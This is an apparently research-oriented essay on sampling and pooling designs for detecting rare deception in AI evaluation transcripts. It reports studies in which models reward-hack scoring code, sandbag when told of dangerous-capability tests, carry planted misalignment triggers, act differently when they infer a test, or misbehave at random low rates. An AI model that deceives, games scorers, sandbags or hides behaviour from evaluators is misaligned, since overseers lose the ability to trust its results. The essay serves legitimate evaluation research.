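At zero, knowing an item's block does not help to predict its result. At one, all items in a block have the same result.

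For example, suppose a model deceives in 80% of the runs of one scenario and never in three others. Its average rate is 20%. The squared distance from that average is 0.36 for the first scenario and 0.04 for each of the others, so B, the mean across the four scenarios, is 0.12. The variance within the first scenario is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the variance within each of the others is zero, so W, the mean of these variances, is 0.04. The ICC is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04), or 0.75. If the model deceived in 20% of the runs of every scenario, the average rate would be the same but the ICC would be zero.

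The ICC also determines how much one positive raises the chance that other items in its block are positive. If the prevalence is p and one item is positive, another item from the same block is positive with probability p + ICC × (1 − p). With the earlier example's prevalence of 0.2 and ICC of 0.75, this is 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 80%. In the running example, the ICC by scenario is about zero for the scattered arrangement, about 0.5 for the two half-blocks and one for the whole block.

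### Repeated runs of one prompt

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC of ordinary task success, usually with 64 runs per question. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need tools and several steps, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. The lowest value came from GPT-4o with web search on the hardest GAIA questions, where it succeeded only 6.6% of the time. By the formula above, if one run of a question there succeeded, another run of the same question had about a 35% chance of succeeding.

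Rare failures can also cluster strongly. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small models 5,694 prompts about risky subjects. They ran each prompt five times and, in a separate later experiment, 150 times. One model, Gemma 3n E4B, gave unsafe answers 0.63% of the time. If those failures had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, about 3,500 prompts would have produced at least one unsafe answer in 150 runs, but only 290 did.

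Those 290 prompts failed in about 12% of their runs on average, or two or three failures in a scenario with 20 runs. With two failures per affected scenario, the block search described earlier needed up to 167 tests instead of 225, a much smaller saving than for half-blocks. The other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, failed more often, giving unsafe answers in about 28% of runs on its 1,554 affected prompts. Both models ran at a low temperature, which makes repeated answers more alike, so failures might cluster less at ordinary settings. The failures were also unsafe answers, which don't necessarily involve deception.

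Cheating on evaluations is closer to the behaviour an evaluator would look for. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an early version of OpenAI's o3 that exploited flaws in scoring code instead of doing the work. METR, which evaluates AI models' abilities, found this in 0.7% of runs on a set of tasks called HCAST. On one task from another set, RE-Bench, the model eventually cheated in every run. Cheating was over 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function. In a separate test of one task, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists.

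METR used the clustering much as a block search does. It first looked for RE-Bench runs with suspiciously high scores, then examined every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. This uncovered far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed to raise the score. The model usually described its cheating openly in the transcript, so the evidence doesn't show that concealed deception clusters in the same way.

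Repeating the same prompts also has a limit. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes randomness in the answers to a fixed question from randomness in which questions the evaluator chose, and points out that running a fixed set of questions cannot measure or reduce the second kind. More runs of 500 scenarios would show more precisely which of them produce deception, but would reveal nothing about scenarios that nobody wrote.

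### Templates and subjects

Many benchmarks contain obvious blocks, such as several questions about one passage or a single question translated into many languages (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024). An evaluator can record these groups before running the benchmark.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how concentrated failures inside a template can be. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy.) The researchers turned school maths problems into nine templates and made about 100,000 variants of each by changing names and numbers. They tested three models and counted a variant as a failure only if most of several answers were wrong.

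In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B involved a recipe with a "1" for cups of water, which led the model to make an unnecessary unit conversion. In a third, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35, which the model multiplied incorrectly by 43. A tester who has the template can list every value in advance, and so knows all the candidate blocks, but would be unlikely to guess that most failures would involve 2/7.

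Kim and colleagues find these values while estimating the failure rate:

1. They draw variants with every value equally likely and record which ones fail.
2. They raise the probability of the values that appeared in failures and draw again, for ten rounds.
3. They correct for the uneven draw. If a variant is now 50 times as likely to appear as before, each of its failures counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

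They also keep some probability on every variant, so that the search cannot rule any out. For one model on one template, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than even sampling to reach the same precision. The reduction was less than 20-fold for every other combination of model and template, and there was almost no gain on a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and the failures were more spread out.

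These were ordinary maths errors, and the majority vote made them look more systematic by removing occasional slips. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one template, the saving rose from a factor of 3.7 with four answers per vote to 16.4 with sixteen. An evaluator looking for deception could not use such a vote, because a model that lies in 12% of runs of a scenario would almost always pass.

Broad subjects make much weaker blocks, at least for comparisons between models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the question-by-question difference in results within nine pairs of models that had neighbouring scores on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. With the test's 14 subjects as blocks, the median ICC of these differences was 0.001 and the highest was 0.036. Grouping questions by difficulty gave a median of 0.019 and a maximum of 0.19. These differences exclude difficulties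 that both models share, so a single model's errors may cluster more by subject than the figures suggest. Even a small ICC can matter for confidence limits when blocks contain hundreds of questions.

The type of task can also determine whether sandbagging is visible in the scores. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested models with prompts designed to induce sandbagging. Once a model had expressed the intention to underperform, it nearly always answered arithmetic questions wrongly. On MMLU, a broader multiple-choice test, GPT-4o-mini expressed the same intention but still correctly answered 78% of the questions it had got right under normal conditions. An evaluator who used scores to define the blocks would mark arithmetic as affected but might miss that the model had intended to sandbag on MMLU too.

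### Triggers that cut across subjects

*DecepEval* provides the most direct evidence on how deception is distributed. Each of its 1,532 pairs contains a neutral version of a task and an otherwise identical version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive unnoticed or a conflict between goals. Across nine models and three families of tasks, these inducements raised the deception rate by an average of 42 percentage points. The last column below gives the ICC calculated from the published rates, with the neutral and induced runs as two equal blocks.

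| Model and type of task | Neutral | Induced | ICC by condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, long tasks | 3.1% | 99.6% | 0.93 |
| GPT 5.6-Sol, long tasks | 1.5% | 47.8% | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 20.4% | 64.4% | 0.20 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash, tool use | 4.9% | 27.1% | 0.09 |

The inducements raised deception in all ten subject categories. With an inducement, the rates were nearly the same in medicine (74.3%), law (72.8%) and finance (72.7%), but much lower in software engineering (37.2%), where tests can expose a false claim. Subject labels would separate software from the rest, but would be little help in finding the deception within medicine, law or finance. An evaluator could instead label every scenario for pressure, incentives and similar conditions before seeing any results, and group the scenarios into blocks by those labels.

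The effects of such labels may not simply add up. When the researchers added further inducements to 600 tool-use tasks for Claude Opus 5, deception fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with four, while explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Under the model of overlapping communities described earlier, belonging to two affected groups would instead raise the risk. The researchers tested only one model and added the inducements in a fixed order.

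Knowing which blocks of tasks one model fails on may help a tester predict the failures of a closely related model. In *DecepEval*, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had similar rates of deception across all three families of tasks. Models from different developers could show opposite patterns. With inducements, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 81% of tool-use tasks and 22% of coding tasks, while Sonnet 5 deceived in 36% of tool-use tasks and 68% of coding tasks.

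Other experiments also suggest that failures depend on features of the prompt. In the sandbagging experiment by Haroen and colleagues, the cue was the note about a dangerous-capability evaluation, which accompanied 135 different data-analysis tasks. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. The models did not scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to act as agents or gave them a hidden goal.

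In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the trigger themselves. Scenarios are harder to label when the trigger is something the model believes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to behave differently when it infers from a prompt on any subject that it is being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The block is then every prompt that the model takes for a test, and the transcripts may not show which prompts those are.

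### Using known failures to find others

Even a rough idea of where failures occur can help an evaluator decide where to look next. In the five-run stage of Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, 4,923 prompts produced no failures from Qwen and 5,610 produced none from Gemma. In the later 150 runs, 790 of those Qwen prompts and 214 of those Gemma prompts produced at least one failure.

The researchers trained a classifier on the results of the first five runs, using the wording and meaning of each prompt. They then used it to rank only prompts from groups it had not seen in training. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Ranking prompts only by their similarity to known failures did nearly as well, at about 24% and 17%.

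This is useful for choosing which prompts to run again, but not for declaring the others safe, since about 75% of Qwen's hidden failures and 81% of Gemma's lay outside the top 10%. The method also needs known failures to learn from. The first five runs exposed 771 failing prompts for Qwen and 84 for Gemma, but an evaluator who has found no deception has none. The automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers.

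Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, generate new questions to map a model's weaknesses. At each step, their system either moves to a new topic or varies an earlier question. It favours questions whose variants often cause failures and questions it has rarely explored. It uses web searches and code to check the correct answers.

The system then groups the failures by both the question and a description of the error. Huang and colleagues argue that grouping by the question alone would sort failures by topic and mix different causes together. To find where each weakness ends, the system compares failures at the edge of a group with similar questions that the model answered correctly. Starting from MMLU questions, the system produced questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B got wrong 86% of the time. These figures measure how well the search finds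 errors and are a poor guide to how common errors are in normal use.

ProbeLLM covers only ordinary errors with checkable answers, so an evaluator would need another way to verify deception. It also groups failures only after they are known, so an evaluator who wanted to use those groups as blocks would have to test them on new runs.

### Triggers nobody has thought of

A trigger can cluster deception strongly in a way that the evaluator's grouping doesn't capture at all. Suppose the details of a scenario vary from run to run, and the model deceives whenever a deadline falls on a weekend. If this happens in one run of each of 20 scenarios, the deceptive transcripts form the scattered arrangement. The ICC is then about zero when transcripts are grouped by scenario, but one when they are grouped by whether the deadline falls on a weekend.

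Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, created models with triggers of this kind. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but did so 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard test but rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer formatted as a Python string. Misaligned answers include harmful advice as well as lies. The researchers knew which cues to try because they had chosen the training data.

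Developers can also create triggers by accident, as Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training*. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers built a tool that tries combinations of prompt features, such as language or format, and concentrates on those that produce the worst responses. To check the failures it found, they rewrote the prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version. The failure rates fell only slightly, so these were stable patterns rather than one-off errors. They were odd behaviour rather than deception, but a similar search could suggest blocks that an evaluator would not have thought of. It would need a good description of the failure and a list of features that included the trigger.

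Sandbagging failures can also cluster in ways a tester wouldn't expect. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1% of the time when told to sandbag. Its wrong answers would therefore depend partly on the position of the correct option, and a tester who grouped questions only by subject would miss this.

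If a trigger never appears in the evaluation, no way of arranging the pools can reveal it. Forecasting can partly help when the goal is estimation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses each query's probability of producing a harmful output, instead of waiting for one to occur. It used the highest probabilities in a set of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how common more dangerous queries would be, even when the set contained none of them. But such a forecast extends a pattern among the tested queries, so it is unlikely to account for a trigger that was absent from all of them.

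### Failures at random times

A model could also misbehave without any trigger. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some models, when instructed to, can take an action rarely and at random. Such failures would have an ICC of zero under every map, so no choice of blocks would reduce the number of tests needed to identify them.

Scattered failures could come from chance or from an unknown trigger, and rerunning the affected transcripts can help tell which. Suppose the evaluator reruns the prompt from one deceptive transcript ten times, with the same names, dates and files. If deception occurs at random in 0.2% of runs, the chance of seeing it again in those ten is about 2%. If it recurs in several of them, something in the prompt probably triggers it, and the evaluator can change one detail at a time to find out what.

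## Which design gives the strongest guarantee for the same effort?

The best design depends on what the evaluator wants to guarantee. To detect deception in a finished collection, it is enough to read a random sample of about 1,390 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the sample works better if it is spread evenly over the scenarios. Pooling whole scenarios takes fewer judge runs but far more reading, and it does worst when all the deception is in one scenario. To put an upper bound on how often the model will fail in untested scenarios, the evaluator needs to test more scenarios, and neither pooling nor repeated runs can replace them.

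### Two guarantees

If these 10,000 transcripts include 20 or more deceptive ones, the evaluator has at least a 95% chance of finding one. The uncertainty comes from the random choice of transcripts and the judge's errors. Because the transcripts already exist, the evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about how the model behaves elsewhere.

Veterinarians use the same kind of guarantee when they test a shipment of animals or try to show that a country is free of a disease after an outbreak. They choose a "design prevalence" (0.2% here) and calculate how many animals to test. If every test is negative, they can be 95% confident that the true prevalence is lower. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) lists versions of the calculation for imperfect tests, pooled samples and herds.

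*The limit for new scenarios.* The evaluator uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the model's true failure rate. If the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times with freshly drawn scenarios, the true rate would be at or below the calculated limit at least 95% of the time. The limit applies only to scenarios from the same source as the tested ones, and only if the evaluator drew the tested ones at random.

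A perfect judge that read all 10,000 transcripts would settle whether they contain deception. The rate of deception in new scenarios would still be uncertain, because the transcripts cover only 500 scenarios.

### Sampling single transcripts

The detection percentages below are illustrative calculations. They assume that the judge makes no mistakes when it reads one transcript at a time and that it never raises a false alarm.

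In a simple random sample of n transcripts, each deceptive transcript has a probability of about 1 − n/10,000 of staying out of the sample. The chance of missing all 20 is therefore about

(1 − n/10,000)²⁰,

which falls to 5% when n is about 1,390. The answer is the same for all three arrangements, because a random sample is equally likely to miss any set of 20 transcripts.

If the evaluator reads only 500 runs, a random sample detects the deception 64% of the time. The evaluator could instead read one randomly chosen run from each of the 500 scenarios. By the earlier figures, this also detects the deception 64% of the time if the failures are scattered, but 75% of the time if they fill half the runs in each of two scenarios, and every time if they fill all the runs in one scenario.

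Reading all 20 runs of 25 randomly chosen scenarios also takes 500 reads, but it works badly when deception is concentrated in a few scenarios. If only one scenario is affected, it has a 5% chance of being among the 25. Raising that chance to 95% would take 475 scenarios, or 9,500 reads.

The evaluator should therefore spread the reads as widely as possible across scenarios. If the 1,390 reads include two or three runs from every scenario, the chance of detection stays at 95% for scattered failures and rises to 98% for two half-blocks and 100% for one whole block. The evaluator needs to know the scenarios to do this, but not how the failures are arranged.

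If the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each deceptive transcript, the random sample must grow from 1,390 to about 1,540 to give the same guarantee. But a larger sample cannot make up for recurring errors. If all 20 runs of one scenario contain the same lie, and there is a 10% chance that the judge can never recognise it, no design that relies on that judge can detect the deception more than 90% of the time.

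False alarms don't reduce the chance of detection, but somebody has to check them. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of honest transcripts would flag about 28 in a sample of 1,390.

### Pooling whole scenarios

Now suppose the evaluator pools all 20 runs from each scenario and the judge reads each pool as a whole. Assume the judge notices a single deceptive run in a pool 40% of the time and ten or more 90% of the time, and that its errors in different pools are independent. Nobody has measured these sensitivities for deceptive transcripts, but the studies of long inputs suggest that a single deceptive run would be harder to notice.

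The chance of missing everything is then:

- *Scattered:* 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%
- *Two half-blocks:* 0.1², or 1%
- *One whole block:* 10%

The judge is most likely to detect deception when the deceptive runs are scattered across pools, because it then has 20 separate chances. Any one affected pool is easier to detect when it contains many deceptive runs, but if they all fall in a single pool, the judge has only one chance, and a 90% probability of detection falls short of the 95% guarantee.

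Blocks therefore reduce the work of identification, because one positive pool can locate 20 deceptive transcripts, but they leave fewer separate chances of detection. An evaluator who only wants to know whether there is any deception can restore those chances by mixing scenarios within each pool. For example, the evaluator could divide the 500 scenarios into 25 groups of 20 and build each pool from one run of every scenario in a group, which again makes 500 pools of 20 runs. The 20 deceptive runs of a single scenario would then fall into 20 different pools, and the chance of missing them all would drop from 10% to about 0.004%.

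The next table compares these designs. The last three columns give the chance of finding at least one deceptive transcript or positive pool.

| Design | Judge runs | Transcripts read | Scattered | Two half-blocks | One whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 500 | 500 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| One run from every scenario | 500 | 500 | 64% | 75% | 100% |
| Every run of 25 scenarios, judged singly | 500 | 500 | 65% | 10% | 5% |
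| Random sample | 1,390 | 1,390 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Two or three runs from every scenario | 1,390 | 1,390 | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Whole-scenario pools, 70 scenarios | 70 | 1,400 | 68% | 24% | 13% |
| Whole-scenario pools, all scenarios | 500 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| Mixed pools, seven runs from every scenario | 175 | 3,500 | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Mixed pools, all runs | 500 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

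Single reads spread over the scenarios are the best choice if effort means the amount of text the judge reads, as it mostly does for long transcripts. For about the same amount of text, the evaluator could pool only 70 whole scenarios and would usually miss concentrated deception. Mixed pools look better if each judge run takes a lot of effort regardless of length. They reach 95% in all three cases with 175 runs instead of 1,390, although the judge reads two and a half times as much text.

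With one whole block, mixed pools beat whole-scenario pools as long as the judge notices a single deceptive run among 20 more than about 11% of the time. A judge that never noticed fewer than two deceptive runs in a pool would miss every run of the deceptive scenario in mixed pools. Mixed pools also help much less if the judge overlooks the same lie each time, because the 20 chances to catch it are then not really independent.

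Mixing scenarios is a poor choice for finding every positive. If all 20 transcripts in one block are deceptive, mixed pools would lead the evaluator to only about eight of them, assuming single follow-up tests of positive pools. Nine times out of ten, a whole-scenario pool would lead the evaluator to all 20. Wan and colleagues similarly found that grouping related people helped a diluted test find more infections.

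### The rule of three

Many safety benchmarks set no limit for new scenarios. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Benchmarks often presented these proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour without confidence intervals.

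When an evaluation finds no failures, the simplest way to calculate a limit is the rule of three. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. With no failures in 10,000 independent runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

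That is well below the running example's prevalence of 0.2%, but it holds only if the runs are independent. If all 20 runs of a scenario share a prompt and tend to behave alike, the 10,000 transcripts contain much less information about new scenarios.

### The design effect

The usual correction for clustering is the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items in each block and ρ is the intraclass correlation. The formula comes from adding up the variance within a block. If one result has variance σ², then m independent results have a total variance of mσ². Correlation adds a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which raises the total to mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing the number of items by D gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give equally precise results.

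Stevenson illustrates the effect with a survey of donated cooking stoves. Researchers visit about 75 households in each village to see who still uses the stove, and the intraclass correlation within villages is 0.20. The design effect is 1 + 74 × 0.20, or 15.8, so they need 96 villages to reach the precision they want. If villages vary widely in size, the design effect rises to 19.1 and they need 115. Very unequal numbers of runs per scenario would raise an evaluation's design effect in the same way.

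With 20 runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 10,000 transcripts count as about 950 independent ones. The limit after a clean result then rises from 0.03% to about 0.3%. A ρ of 0.5 is within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for repeated runs of agent tasks, although Stevenson calls values above 0.4 uncommon for diseases.

The rule of three gives only a rough limit when used with the effective sample size, because the design effect corrects for variance, not for the chance of seeing no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a beta-binomial model, in which failure rates vary between blocks according to a beta distribution. With 500 blocks of 20 and a ρ of 0.5, this model gives a limit of about 0.17%. If affected scenarios instead fail in exactly half their runs and the others never fail, ρ is still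 about 0.5, but the limit is 0.3%. An evaluator who knows only ρ should therefore use the higher figure.

### A clean result cannot reveal ρ

If all 10,000 transcripts are honest, the evaluator cannot tell how failures would cluster. Scores do not vary within or between scenarios, so the evaluator cannot calculate ρ. The same result could come from a model with rare, independent failures or from one that always fails in a few scenarios the evaluator happened not to draw.

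Kaur suggests reporting either an estimate of ρ or an upper bound on it. After a clean result, the evaluator could use an estimate from a more common failure, but deception may cluster differently. The cautious choice is to set ρ to one and count scenarios instead of runs. If none of 500 scenarios fails, the upper limit on the share of scenarios that would produce at least one failure in 20 runs is 3/500, or 0.6%.

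The 0.6% limit also applies to the failure rate of single runs, whatever ρ is. A scenario whose first run fails has at least one failure in its 20 runs, so the failure rate of first runs cannot be higher than the share of scenarios with at least one failure.

Running each of the 500 scenarios only once would have given the same 0.6% limit. In this cautious calculation, the other 9,500 runs don't lower the limit on the failure rate, but they do help find scenarios in which the model fails only occasionally. If a model deceives in 10% of a scenario's runs, one run has a 10% chance of exposing it, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. For the limit on new scenarios, however, 10,000 scenarios with one run each would be much better than 500 with 20 runs each, because finding no failures would give a limit of 0.03%.

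New scenarios help this much only if they are independent. If an evaluator makes 10,000 scenarios by filling in 50 templates and the model's behaviour depends entirely on the template, there are only 50 independent items and the cautious limit is 6%.

Pooling whole scenarios fits this way of counting, because each pool gives one result for one scenario. But it doesn't lower the upper limit on the share of failing scenarios, and the judge's missed failures raise it. After 500 negative pools, the limit is 0.6% divided by the judge's sensitivity, which is about 0.7% for scenarios in which at least half the runs fail and 1.5% for scenarios with a single failure.

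The arrangement matters when the evaluator does find failures, too. All three arrangements give the same estimate of 0.2%, but not the same upper limit:

- *Scattered:* treating the 20 failures as independent gives a limit of about 0.29%.
- *Two half-blocks:* two failing scenarios in 500 give a limit of about 1.3% for the share of such scenarios. If they all fail half the time, the limit for single runs is about 0.6%.
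- *One whole block:* one failing scenario in 500 gives a limit of about 0.95%.

### What a clean red-team result can show

In a red-team evaluation, people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur calculated how far a clean result should change a tester's mind about two possible harm rates. If the rates are p₁ and p₀, with p₁ the higher, a clean result from n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of p₁ by

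[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by almost 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by only about 1.3, which is barely any evidence.

The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. When a tester compares two possible rates, one half the other, shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate takes 458 clean results if the higher rate is 1%, about 4,600 if it is 0.1% and about 46,000 if it is 0.01%. Kaur also calculates that if a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a completely clean result cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

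In the running example, about 2,300 independent runs with a clean result would shift the odds tenfold toward a rate of 0.1% rather than 0.2%. If all 10,000 transcripts were independent, a clean result would shift the odds by a factor of more than 20,000. If the runs of each scenario always agreed, there would be only 500 independent results, and the shift would be a factor of about 1.6.

These figures assume that the prompts represent the situations the tester cares about. Kaur points out that a model could be harmless on every test prompt and still fail often in real use, in situations the test hardly covers. Without an assumption that links the test to real use, a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate in real use. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries.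 The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

Evaluators also need to state what they counted. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported problems on four of 328 harmful prompts. The developers had sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, not responses. Readers can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that led to problems, but they cannot work out how often a single response was harmful.

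Better elicitation can provide more evidence than adding prompts. Suppose a red-team procedure succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attempt then shifts the odds ninefold towards the acceptable model. In Kaur's comparison, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence when the two models' harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. To measure the procedure's success rate against dangerous models, a tester needs a model known to be dangerous, and the measurement will be too optimistic if the real target recognises the test and hides its behaviour.

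A long series of attempts by one expert counts as a single trial in this calculation, because each attempt depends on the last. Counting every prompt separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Shortened safety benchmarks

Several other methods also reduce the cost of evaluation, but most of them estimate an average and so provide neither guarantee. Shortened benchmarks show the difference clearly. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted a statistical model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. In this model, the probability that a language model responds safely to an item is

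P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's ability is θ, the item's difficulty is b, and a describes how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer can then choose each new item to suit the current estimate of θ.

About ten items chosen this way were enough to estimate a model's score on three of the benchmarks, with errors 18–34% lower than for ten random items and a cost reduction of 97–99%. The advantage shrank with longer tests, and with 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a similar result for six safety benchmarks. Adaptive selection reduced the number of items about a hundredfold where items differed widely in how well they separated models, and less where they did not.

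These methods work partly by avoiding the items that matter most in a search for rare failures. An item's information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing and a is the item's discrimination, so it is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. An item that the model fails 0.2% of the time provides less than a hundredth of the information of an item with the same discrimination that it fails half the time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed items on which every model got the same result, which could not help tell the models apart. Pooling combines such items instead of dropping them.

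Ten random transcripts from the running example would include a deceptive one only about 2% of the time, so a shortened benchmark doesn't provide the detection guarantee. It also doesn't provide a limit for new scenarios, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their savings "do not extend the scope of the underlying benchmark."

The same statistical model was more useful for detecting sandbagging. If a model fails easy items but passes difficult ones, its pattern of results is unlikely for any level of ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a check for unlikely patterns caught at least 80% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only some items, but 35% of those in which it changed on every item, because the results then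 resembled those of a different but honest model. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to 94–97%. These models were following an instruction, and a model that chose its own strategy might be harder to catch.

### Active testing

Active testing helps when an evaluator has many items but can label only a few, for example because a human expert has to read them. A second model, the surrogate, predicts where the tested model is likely to do badly. The evaluator samples those items more often and then gives each one a weight that corrects for the uneven sampling.

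In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. They prepared the surrogate only once, by putting a few labelled examples in its prompt. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could help evaluate a model ten times as large. On text-classification tasks, the method typically reduced the error in the estimated average loss by 25–50% compared with random sampling. It did badly in one case where many of the dataset's labels were wrong.

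The method estimates an average over a known collection. It slightly understated its uncertainty, since intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 88% of the time. An evaluator who needs a strict limit could not rely on these intervals without further checks.

Uneven sampling could still reduce the reading needed for the detection guarantee. Suppose a cheap judge scores all 10,000 transcripts for signs of deception, and the evaluator uses the scores to make each deceptive transcript five times as likely as average to enter the sample. An expert would then need to read only about 280 transcripts instead of 1,390 for a 95% chance of finding a deceptive one. But the evaluator cannot know beforehand that the scores are this good. If the judge gives well-phrased lies low scores, the deceptive transcripts will be less likely than average to enter the sample, and the guarantee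 will fail. A safer plan is to keep the full random sample and add the highest-scoring transcripts to it.

### Bayesian sequential sampling

An evaluator can also decide after each result which prompt to run next. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a beta distribution to model each prompt's probability of producing a certain behaviour, and updated it after every run. They then chose the prompt whose next result would most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts exceeded a chosen probability threshold.

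In a comparison of two models on 80 prompts, scored by how often a judge preferred the first model's answer, choosing prompts this way reduced uncertainty faster than running them all in turn. It gave no significant advantage in a test of how often GPT-4o mini refused 100 harmful requests. The model nearly always refused most of the requests, so there was little to gain from choosing among them.

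A search for rare deception resembles the refusal test, since nearly all scenarios will look the same at first. The method treats prompts as independent, so a failure in one scenario doesn't lead it to examine similar ones. It describes a fixed set of prompts and gives no bound on the failure rate for new ones. It would be more useful once an evaluator has found some failing scenarios and wants to learn how often the model fails in each.

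The refusal test shows why repeated runs can be worthwhile. The model refused 98 of the 100 requests when the researchers always took its most likely wording. When they randomly sampled 50 answers to each request, they estimated that only about 94 of the requests had a refusal probability above 95%.

### Estimating very rare failures

Repeated sampling becomes expensive when a prompt produces a failure only once in 10,000 runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate such probabilities with fewer runs. They modified the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change much as Kim and colleagues did with their maths variants. The weight of each answer is

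(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

For example, suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely to come from that version as from the original model. The estimated probability that the original model gives a harmful answer is then (100/2,000)/500, or 0.01%.

Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. They needed about 500 samples to estimate probabilities near 0.01%. They also showed that testing one answer per prompt can miss many harmful responses. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

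This method looks for rare outputs from a known prompt, so it could find occasional deception in a scenario that 20 ordinary runs would usually miss. It doesn't search existing transcripts and so doesn't provide the detection guarantee for these 10,000. It also needs access to the model's weights, a reliable judge, and an unsafe version of the model that fails in much the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues tested it on harmful answers, flattery and invented facts in single replies from models without extended reasoning. Deception by an agent over many steps would be a harder case.

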